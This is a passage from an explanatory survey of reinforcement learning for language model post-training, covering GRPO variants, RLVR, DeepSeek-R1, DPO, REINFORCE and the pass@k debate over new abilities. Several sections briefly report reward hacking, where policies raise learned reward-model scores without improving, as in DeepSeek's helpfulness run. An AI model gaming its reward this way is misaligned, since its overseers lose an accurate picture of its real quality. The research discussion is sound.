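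The other change is in how tokens are weighted. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the longer one gets a tenth as much penalty as each token in the shorter one. This can encourage long wrong answers. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group at once, so each token counts equally.

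Dr. GRPO, another revision from 2025, removes the division by answer length and by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered correctly or nearly always answered incorrectly. If one answer in 64 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 7.9, while Dr. GRPO gives it 0.98. If two answers out of eight are correct, Dr. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25.

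### o1 and Tülu 3

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before each reply, but published few details of the method. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, names o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use reinforcement learning on checkable answers successfully at scale. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, Guo and colleagues list scores of 79.2 per cent for the December 2024 version of o1 and 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model.

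Two months after o1-preview, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy receives a reward only if a program confirms that its output is correct. The team first considered calling it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, Lambert recalls, but many checkable tasks have no single correct answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same tests.

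Tülu 3 was a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. RLVR was the last stage of training, after fine-tuning on examples and direct preference optimization. It used maths problems and instructions that a program could check. The scores of the largest version, with 405 billion weights, show what each stage did:

| After which stage | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) |
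|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 63.4 | 93.6 | 30.4 |
| Preference training | 59.9 | 94.2 | 49.8 |
| RLVR | 67.3 | 95.5 | 51.4 |

Preference training greatly improved Tülu 3's chat performance but made it worse at MATH. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), more than made up the MATH loss, but it raised the average over all the tests, including safety, only from 79.6 to 80.7.

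### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Two months later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose post-training consisted entirely of RLVR. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Guo and colleagues skipped fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. The prompt contained no worked examples and only told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags.

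The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward came from comparing a maths answer with the stored one, or from running code on a set of tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between the right tags, and neither reward scored the reasoning itself.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $202,000, excluding pretraining.

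DeepSeek kept a KL penalty when training R1-Zero but made it very weak, with a $\beta$ of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues had used the penalty partly to keep text within the range where their reward model was reliable. A program that checks a final answer doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes, so that reason for the penalty mostly disappears.

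The January 2025 preprint reported that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The revised version, published in *Nature* that September, gives the final figure as 77.9 per cent. It also reports a clear jump in accuracy when training allowed longer answers after step 8,200, which may explain the difference. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

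Later models have surpassed these scores. Lambert lists one from as early as May 2025, Skywork OR-1, that beat DeepSeek on AIME.

R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although no part of the reward was based on length. Longer answers let the model check its work and try other approaches, which Cobbe and colleagues had found GPT-3 unable to do. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

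Guo and colleagues say the model developed these habits by itself, but its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened patterns the model had already learned in pretraining. Whether it also adds new abilities is a separate dispute.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. Most of the pretraining text was in these two languages, and the reward did not depend on which one the model used. The model was also a poor general assistant because it had trained only on problems with checkable answers.

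### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models

DeepSeek had used a learned reward model in *DeepSeekMath*, but for R1-Zero it rejected both reward models that score whole answers and those that score individual steps. Guo and colleagues say that in large-scale training, a policy tends to find ways to get high scores from these models without reasoning any better. Retraining the reward models to keep up would take more computing and complicate the training process.

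In one example, DeepSeek trained a model using a reward model for helpfulness. The reward model's scores kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have published a comparable full-size run with a process reward model, so the case against grading individual steps is less well documented.

Rule-based rewards limited the questions DeepSeek could use. The answers to its 26,000 maths problems were all numbers, expressions or equations, and the team left out proofs because they are hard to check. Its 22,000 science questions were all multiple choice. Real software engineering played only a small part because the tests took too long to run.

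### How preferences came back in R1

The finished product, DeepSeek-R1, kept R1-Zero's reasoning ability but was much easier to use. DeepSeek again began with the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. The team collected R1-Zero solutions with correct answers, had people and another model rewrite them in a readable, conversational style, and fine-tuned on a few thousand of the results.
2. Reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards, plus a new one equal to the share of words in the intended language. A solution with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9 for an English question.
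3. The model from the second stage wrote many solutions, and the team kept the correct ones, as in STaR. They fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

In a test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the text in one language but made the model slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek used the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning they can read.

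The scores after each stage show how differently the stages affected reasoning and chat:

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following precise instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

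R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, so the extra training stages mostly made it more useful in other ways. The large rise in chat quality came in the fourth stage, which introduced reward models.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later extended to cover R1, argues that DeepSeek could add preference rewards only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. Even so, DeepSeek used them in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final reply, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

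These preferences came only partly from people. To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had its own chat model, DeepSeek-V3, judge 66,000 pairs of replies, four times each. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as judge, so some of R1's gain there may reflect preferences that the two judges share.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, introduced its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week as R1. Lambert lists it as a similar effort to scale up reinforcement learning, with strong AIME results. Moonshot did not release the model's weights, but DeepSeek released R1's, so other groups could study R1 and build on it. By the end of 2025, Lambert's list of notable reports on reasoning models had more than 20 entries.

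### The return of step grading

A reward for the final answer still scores a lucky guess the same as a sound argument, a weakness that Uesato and colleagues measured. Researchers have therefore kept looking for ways to grade steps without a network that the policy can exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that process reward models can speed up learning but warns against using them as the main reward, for much the same reason as DeepSeek.

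*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a network to check each step of a solution. Every operation has declared input and output types, and the program checks that each step matches them. This method needs no step labels and leaves no learned judge to exploit. But a step can have the right types and still be the wrong thing to do, so type checks can't fully replace a judgement about the reasoning.

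*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge solutions and rewards it only for a correct verdict on the outcome. A model that examines the steps carefully is more likely to reach the right verdict, so it also gets better at finding faulty steps without any step labels. Uesato and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels they were trained on.

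## Which methods from the game era survived?

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, an algorithm closely related to PPO, which OpenAI used to train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. But DeepSeek left out most of the other methods behind the game-playing agents, including value functions, tree search and training against an opponent. The main reason is that writing a reply is mathematically a much simpler problem than playing a game.

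### A reply as a single choice

In Dota 2, the agent cannot know what will follow from an action, because the opponents react and most of the map is hidden. It therefore makes sense to see the result before choosing the next move. When a language model picks a token, the program simply appends it to the text. Adding the same token to the same text always gives the same result, so the model needs no experience to predict it.

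The model doesn't have to react to anything while it writes, so all the randomness comes from its own sampling. Sampling 200 tokens one after another is equivalent to drawing one complete reply from all possible replies, where each reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the reward also comes only at the end, the intermediate steps don't need separate scores. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Back to Basics* that the problem has only two states, the prompt and the finished reply.

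The reply doesn't affect the next prompt either, because prompts come from a dataset. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states the general rule that reinforcement learning reduces to a contextual bandit if actions don't affect the next situation. Machine translation researchers had already used this idea, treating a whole translated sentence as one action.

As a result, much of the difficulty of games disappears. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of the single-choice view is that the agent need not explore to learn how its environment behaves. The number of choices is still a difficulty, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens. Learning by trying them would be hopeless if pretraining had not already made nearly all of them extremely improbable.

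Some researchers still prefer to treat each token as an action. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues that treating the whole response as one action ignores that a language model writes one token at a time, and prevents individual tokens from being rewarded. This simplification is also inexact when something other than the model adds to the text, such as a user's answer or the output of a program.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

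For a single choice, we can write down the ideal result of training without doing any training. Suppose the reward for reply $y$ is $r(y)$, the starting model gives it probability $\rho(y)$, and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$. Training tries to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

Ziegler and colleagues' work on GPT-2 used the solution, which is proportional to the starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. To see why it is the best possible, define

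$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Put this in place of $r(y)$ in the first formula, and the terms with $\rho$ cancel. What is left is

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

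The first term does not depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first reply's weight is 0.8 × $e^0$ = 0.8, and the second's is 0.2 × $e^2$ ≈ 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives new probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65.

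The best policy therefore still gives the worthless reply about a third of the time. Its average reward is 0.65, or 0.41 after the penalty. A policy that always gave the second reply would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, leaving about 0.20. The starting model has no penalty and also averages 0.20.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly because computing $Z$ means summing over every possible reply. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids this sum by starting from the rearranged version, which expresses the reward in terms of the best policy. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two replies' rewards, and $Z$ is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels.

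Their method, known as DPO, puts the policy's own probabilities where the reward model's scores used to be:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The formula uses only probabilities that the language model can compute for stored replies, so training needs no reward model and the policy doesn't have to generate any text.

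In the example above, suppose people prefer the second reply 73 per cent of the time, as a reward difference of 1 implies. When the policy gives the first reply a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.65, the term for the second reply is 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) = 0.59 and the term for the first is 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8) = −0.41. The difference between the terms is 1.0, which matches the reward difference, so the policy that minimises DPO's loss is the same one that reinforcement learning would have targeted.

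Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, by an amount that depends on how wrong the policy's implied rewards are. At the start, the two replies have equal implied rewards and the example has a weight of 0.5. When the preferred reply's implied reward is higher by 1, the weight falls to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

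DPO's weakness is that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If training changes the policy enough, the policy will write replies unlike any that people compared, and the data can't correct them. Reinforcement learning instead scores the replies the policy currently writes. DPO's advantage of not needing a separate reward model also matters less for maths problems, where a verifier already provides the reward and can score any number of new answers.

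### The return of REINFORCE

Policy gradients survived the move to language models better than any other method from the game era. PPO is a policy gradient method with many added components, and it can require four large networks in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function. Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much of this was necessary for RLHF.

"Back to Basics" argued that PPO's precautions suit policies that start from random weights, where one bad update can wreck training. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates should be less erratic. In the paper's experiments, clipping, which limits how far an update can move the policy, took effect less than 5 per cent of the time, and turning it off helped slightly if anything. If each batch is used for only one update, clipping has no effect,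 because the old and new probabilities are still equal when the program computes that update. Clipping seems to matter more in long runs on reasoning problems, where DeepSeek and the DAPO team both found it worth loosening the limits.

The value function was also less useful than expected. PPO can use it to replace part of the actual outcome with an estimate, which reduces noise but adds error if the estimate is wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues got higher rewards as they relied more on the actual outcome.

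"Back to Basics" (2024) returned to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm from 1992, and treated each reply as one action. Its simplest baseline was a running average of past rewards. A better version, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), samples several replies to each prompt and subtracts the average reward of the others from each reply's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a wrong one 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. These are the advantages from Dr. GRPO, 0.75 and −0.25, multiplied by 8/7, so the two baselines differ only in the size of the update.

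GPT-4 then judged how often each method's reply was better than a reference reply. The figures are percentages, and Pythia and Llama are the two families of pretrained models:

| Method | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four replies per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
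| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in all three tests. I would not read much into the largest gap, though.

 

In the Llama test, replies from the model trained with PPO averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for the one trained with REINFORCE, which suggests that this PPO run had gone wrong. A language model judged the replies, and the team did not check its verdicts against human judgments. The evidence that REINFORCE can match PPO is stronger than the evidence that it is better.

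GRPO and RLOO both dropped the value function for language models and used a group average as the baseline instead. This works because a program can restart from the same prompt any number of times. A value function is much harder to replace in Dota 2, where it estimates the expected outcome from the agent's current situation. Two games that start identically soon diverge, so the average result of several games would be a poor baseline for a decision 10,000 steps in.

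Silver and Sutton say in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that RLHF side-stepped value functions by using human experts in place of machine-estimated values. That is true of the reward, but InstructGPT's version of PPO still trained a value function.

### Discounting

Language model training usually sets the discount factor to 1, which means no discounting. Every reply ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite without a discount. Because the only reward arrives at the end of the reply, a discount would mostly penalise long answers. Even OpenAI Five's mild discount factor of 0.9993 per step would leave the first token of a 5,000-token solution with only 3 per cent of the final reward. AlphaStar also used no discount.

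### "Just barely RL"

Because RLHF dropped so much of the game-era toolkit, some researchers doubted that it counted as reinforcement learning. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy made this argument in a post titled *RLHF is just barely RL* (quoted in Willison 2024). He imagined training AlphaGo with human feedback. People would choose which of two Go positions they liked better, and a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons.

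Karpathy thought this would fail for two reasons. Looking good to people is not the same as winning, and the policy would soon find positions that the reward model wrongly scored very highly. The second problem is why RLHF on language models has to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could keep improving. Karpathy still considered RLHF useful because most people find it easier to pick the best of several poems than to write a good one.

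One reply to Karpathy's complaint is that RLHF fits the ordinary definition of reinforcement learning. A policy acts, receives a numerical reward and changes to get higher rewards, often with the same algorithm that OpenAI used for Dota 2. The definition doesn't require the reward to measure success accurately, so his complaint is better understood as being about the reward than the method.

Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. But OpenAI released o1-preview the following month, and R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps on checkable answers, followed four months later. Karpathy had also asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. DeepSeek went back to reward models for general helpfulness but used them only briefly, which fits the original complaint.

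### Exploration

DQN explored by acting at random some of the time. This works poorly for text, because a 100-token answer with a tenth of its tokens chosen at random would almost certainly be wrong. Language model training instead relies mostly on ordinary sampling from the policy, which produces varied answers that still make sense. Silver and Sutton say that strong priors from human data reduced the need for exploration.

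Exploration is still a problem in language model post-training, and *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a key bottleneck. A game agent explores largely by reaching new situations, but a language model gets its prompts from a fixed set, so it has to try different answers to the same prompt.

Their remedy, tested on chess, is to list the allowed moves in the prompt. The model proposes a group of moves, and a chess engine scores them. If the group does not include the best move, the program deletes the moves already tried from the list and asks again, until the model proposes the best move or the attempts run out.

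Suppose the model gives the best move a probability of 1 per cent. Eight samples have about an 8 per cent chance of including it. If the program then removes other moves that together had 90 per cent of the probability, and the model's relative preferences among the rest stay the same, the best move's probability rises to 10 per cent. Another eight samples then have a 57 per cent chance of including it. The method improved puzzle solving and full games compared with strong baselines. It depends on having a short list of every possible action, such as the legal moves in chess, and an essay question has no such list.

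### Tree search

AlphaZero searched ahead through possible moves, then trained its network to imitate the result. DeepSeek tried the same approach with reasoning and listed it among the unsuccessful attempts in its January 2025 preprint on R1 (Guo et al.). The team divided answers into smaller parts, searched over the parts with the guidance of a value model, and trained on the solutions it found.

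The first problem was the number of branches. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, which makes roughly 43,000 sequences of three moves, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 sequences of three tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each node, but this limit could trap the search among mediocre solutions. The second problem was the value model, which had to judge unfinished reasoning and was hard to train well. Search could improve answers when paired with a value model trained in advance, but the team could not get the repeated improvement that had made AlphaZero strong.

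DeepMind had more success with AlphaProof, which combined AlphaZero's method with a language model and the proof checker Lean. A proof in Lean is a series of commands, and after each one Lean either reports an error or shows what remains to be proved. The language model suggests commands, the search explores them, and the network learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

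At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

Lean gave AlphaProof much of what the rules of chess had given AlphaZero. Each proof step led to a definite new state, Lean rejected illegal steps immediately, and a finished proof was certain to be correct. DeepSeek, by contrast, searched through ordinary prose, where a faulty step looks much like a sound one.

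Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested *PriorZero*, a system that uses search without a proof checker, on text adventures. It combines a language model of 3 billion parameters with a learned model of the game, similar to MuZero's. The language model suggests actions only for the current position, because later positions in the search exist only as lists of numbers that it cannot process. The search starts from the average of the probabilities that the two models give each action, so an action given 0.1 by the game model and 0.7 by the language model starts at 0.4.

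The game model's value function also provides the advantages for training the language model with PPO. Xiong and colleagues found that the combination reached high scores much sooner than the same system without a language model on two of four games, and finished with a higher score on the adventure game Zork. They compared it with training a language model directly by reinforcement learning on only one game, where direct training stayed at a low score in a single run. Zork takes more than 300 steps, with over 50 possible actions at each, and a value function, a discount and a search were all useful again at that length.

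### Self-play

Self-play always gave AlphaZero an opponent about as strong as itself. Answering a question involves no opponent, so most language model training does not use self-play. Two projects from 2025 tried to bring it back.

*SPIRAL* (2025) had a language model play simple games against itself, including noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The reward was the result of the game. Because one side can have an advantage, the program kept a separate baseline for each role. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on Kuhn poker alone improved its results on maths tests by 8.6 per cent, although the training included no maths problems. The model's maths ability came from pretraining, though, and some of the improvement may reflect better habits in laying out an answer, which it could have learned from other tasks.

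*Absolute Zero* (2025) used a single model as both teacher and student. The model wrote small programming tasks, such as working out what a piece of code would print, and then tried to solve them, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. The teacher's reward was 1 minus the student's success rate, or 0 if the student always failed. A task solved in two of eight attempts gave a reward of 0.75, and one solved every time gave 0. This pushed the tasks towards the limit of the model's ability, which is the level of challenge a well-matched opponent provides in chess. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on average in maths and coding than similar models trained on human-selected problems.

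### Games as tests for language models

Games are still convenient for research because their rules determine who won, and some are surprisingly difficult for language models. Unlike AlphaZero, a language model writes its moves as text and can write illegal ones.

Zhang and colleagues review several earlier chess studies. In one, researchers trained language models on puzzles with GRPO and found that listing the legal moves in the prompt was important for learning. Performance still levelled off, apparently because the models had a limited grasp of the rules. In another, *LLM CHESS* (2025), models played by calling software tools. Many of their failures came from misusing the tools or ignoring instructions, so a low score can reflect difficulty with the interface as much as weak chess.

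## Does reinforcement learning give a pretrained model new abilities?

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and random play, so all its skill came from training. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large share of the text on the web, including many solved maths problems and working programs. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME could therefore mean that the model learned new mathematics, or that it became much more reliable at using methods it already had. Since early 2025, researchers have argued about which explanation is right, mostly using a measure called pass@k.

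### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that a model solves with probability $p$, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, give the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each problem in a test 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves half of the problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the rest.

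| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves nine times as many problems as the base model. With 14 or more attempts, the base model solves more, because extra attempts don't help the trained model on problems it never solves. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who wants one good answer, since 64 answers are of little use without a way to tell which is right. A higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, therefore doesn't always mean a more useful model.

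It also can't establish that a model is unable to do something. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax gives every token some probability, so any reply is possible in principle. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 128 samples have a 12 per cent chance of including a success, and 1,024 samples have a 64 per cent chance. A claim that the base model can't solve a problem therefore means only that it didn't solve it in the number of attempts sampled.

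Likewise, a chess player choosing at random among 35 legal moves each turn would produce any particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10^62 tries, but nobody would say that random play already contains the ability to play well. Eliciting an ability and creating one therefore differ in degree, depending on how improbable the behaviour was before training.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

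In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a wide range of models, most of which other groups had trained and released. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Area | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
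| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Maths with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. One trained model led by nearly 30 points on AIME at k = 1 but lost that lead as k rose.

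A model with hundreds of attempts at a maths problem may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

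In the researchers' own training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Changing the algorithm made little difference. With PPO, GRPO, RLOO and three others, the trained model's single-attempt score was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k, so the test can detect such a gain when training produces one. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. They left open whether much longer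 training would change this.

### Longer training in ProRL

ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The training mixed several kinds of reasoning task and used a KL penalty, with occasional resets, to keep the policy stable. The ProRL team reported that the trained model used solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, especially on puzzles where the base model did badly.

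"The Invisible Leash?" retested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question and found that, given enough attempts, the base model could also solve some problems that had seemed to require new abilities. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL got 96 per cent right at the first attempt and the base model 12 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model scored 40 per cent and ProRL 30 per cent.

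A few gains held up. On three puzzle tasks, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved at least once. Several of the researchers who produced this unfavorable count work at Nvidia, and some of them also worked on BroRL.

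After pretraining, the base model in this comparison had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it already had a good deal of reasoning ability before ProRL began. This may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Further work suggests that the losses come partly from how researchers run the training. ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 answers per prompt. *BroRL* continued from that point with 512 answers per prompt, and the model's maths scores began to rise again. An update can lower the probability of a correct answer that was not sampled. This happens less often in large groups, because a correct answer with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from only 0.6 per cent of groups of 512.

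*The Invisible Leash?* also compared reinforcement learning with imitation, which, unlike reinforcement learning, trained the model on solutions it had not written itself. Both methods used the same Qwen model and dataset, and both improved the model. On Minerva, reinforcement learning with DAPO scored 40.8 per cent with one attempt, and imitation scored 36.0 per cent. With 256 attempts, imitation scored 66.9 per cent and reinforcement learning 55.1 per cent.

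### Problems the base model never solves

Public maths tests are a poor way to test for new abilities, because nobody outside the labs knows what was in the models' pretraining data. Several groups have therefore invented tasks that could not have been in any model's training data.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about building factories that sort robots, into a small custom programming language. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a fully correct program and 0 otherwise, did not improve the model because every answer in a group earned 0.

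The team then trained in two stages:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This gave the model something to learn from, though fewer than 1 per cent of its programs were fully correct.
2. The reward switched to 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 steps almost nothing happened. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving all the test puzzles.

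This is the clearest case so far of reinforcement learning taking a model from no observed successes to mastery. In a separate set of tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of familiar features, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled pretraining by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 per cent.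 Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was much less effective because they were too hard for the model.

These results help reconcile the two sides. Pass@k had plenty of room to rise on the artificial tasks, but little on the mathematics and programming tasks that Yue and colleagues tested, because pretraining covers those subjects heavily.

The subject matter of the pretraining data was important too. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue put the same kind of arithmetic into an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data came from that setting. With 1 per cent, it worked even on the longest problems.

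Findings differ on whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and found that the models could then handle more numbers and arrangements of steps they had not seen. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also reports new combinations, provided the model has first mastered the separate skills. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

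Reinforcement learning seems to work much better when the model has already seen some problems that combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples with two linked parts learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five. Without those examples it didn't improve at all, although it could do each part alone. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast on chains of four text operations. Accuracy stayed below 3 per cent with reinforcement learning alone, whereas a model first trained on worked combinations began reinforcement learning at about 40 per cent and reached about 50.

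### Partial credit

The Manufactoria result depended on a reward for partial success. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue that the supposed limits of RLVR come mainly from rewarding only complete success. They trained a Qwen model on a single AIME problem, with either a right-or-wrong reward or partial credit for five steps towards the solution. They also prepared two altered versions of the model, one trained beforehand towards the answer and one away from it.

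| Starting model | Success before | After right-or-wrong reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

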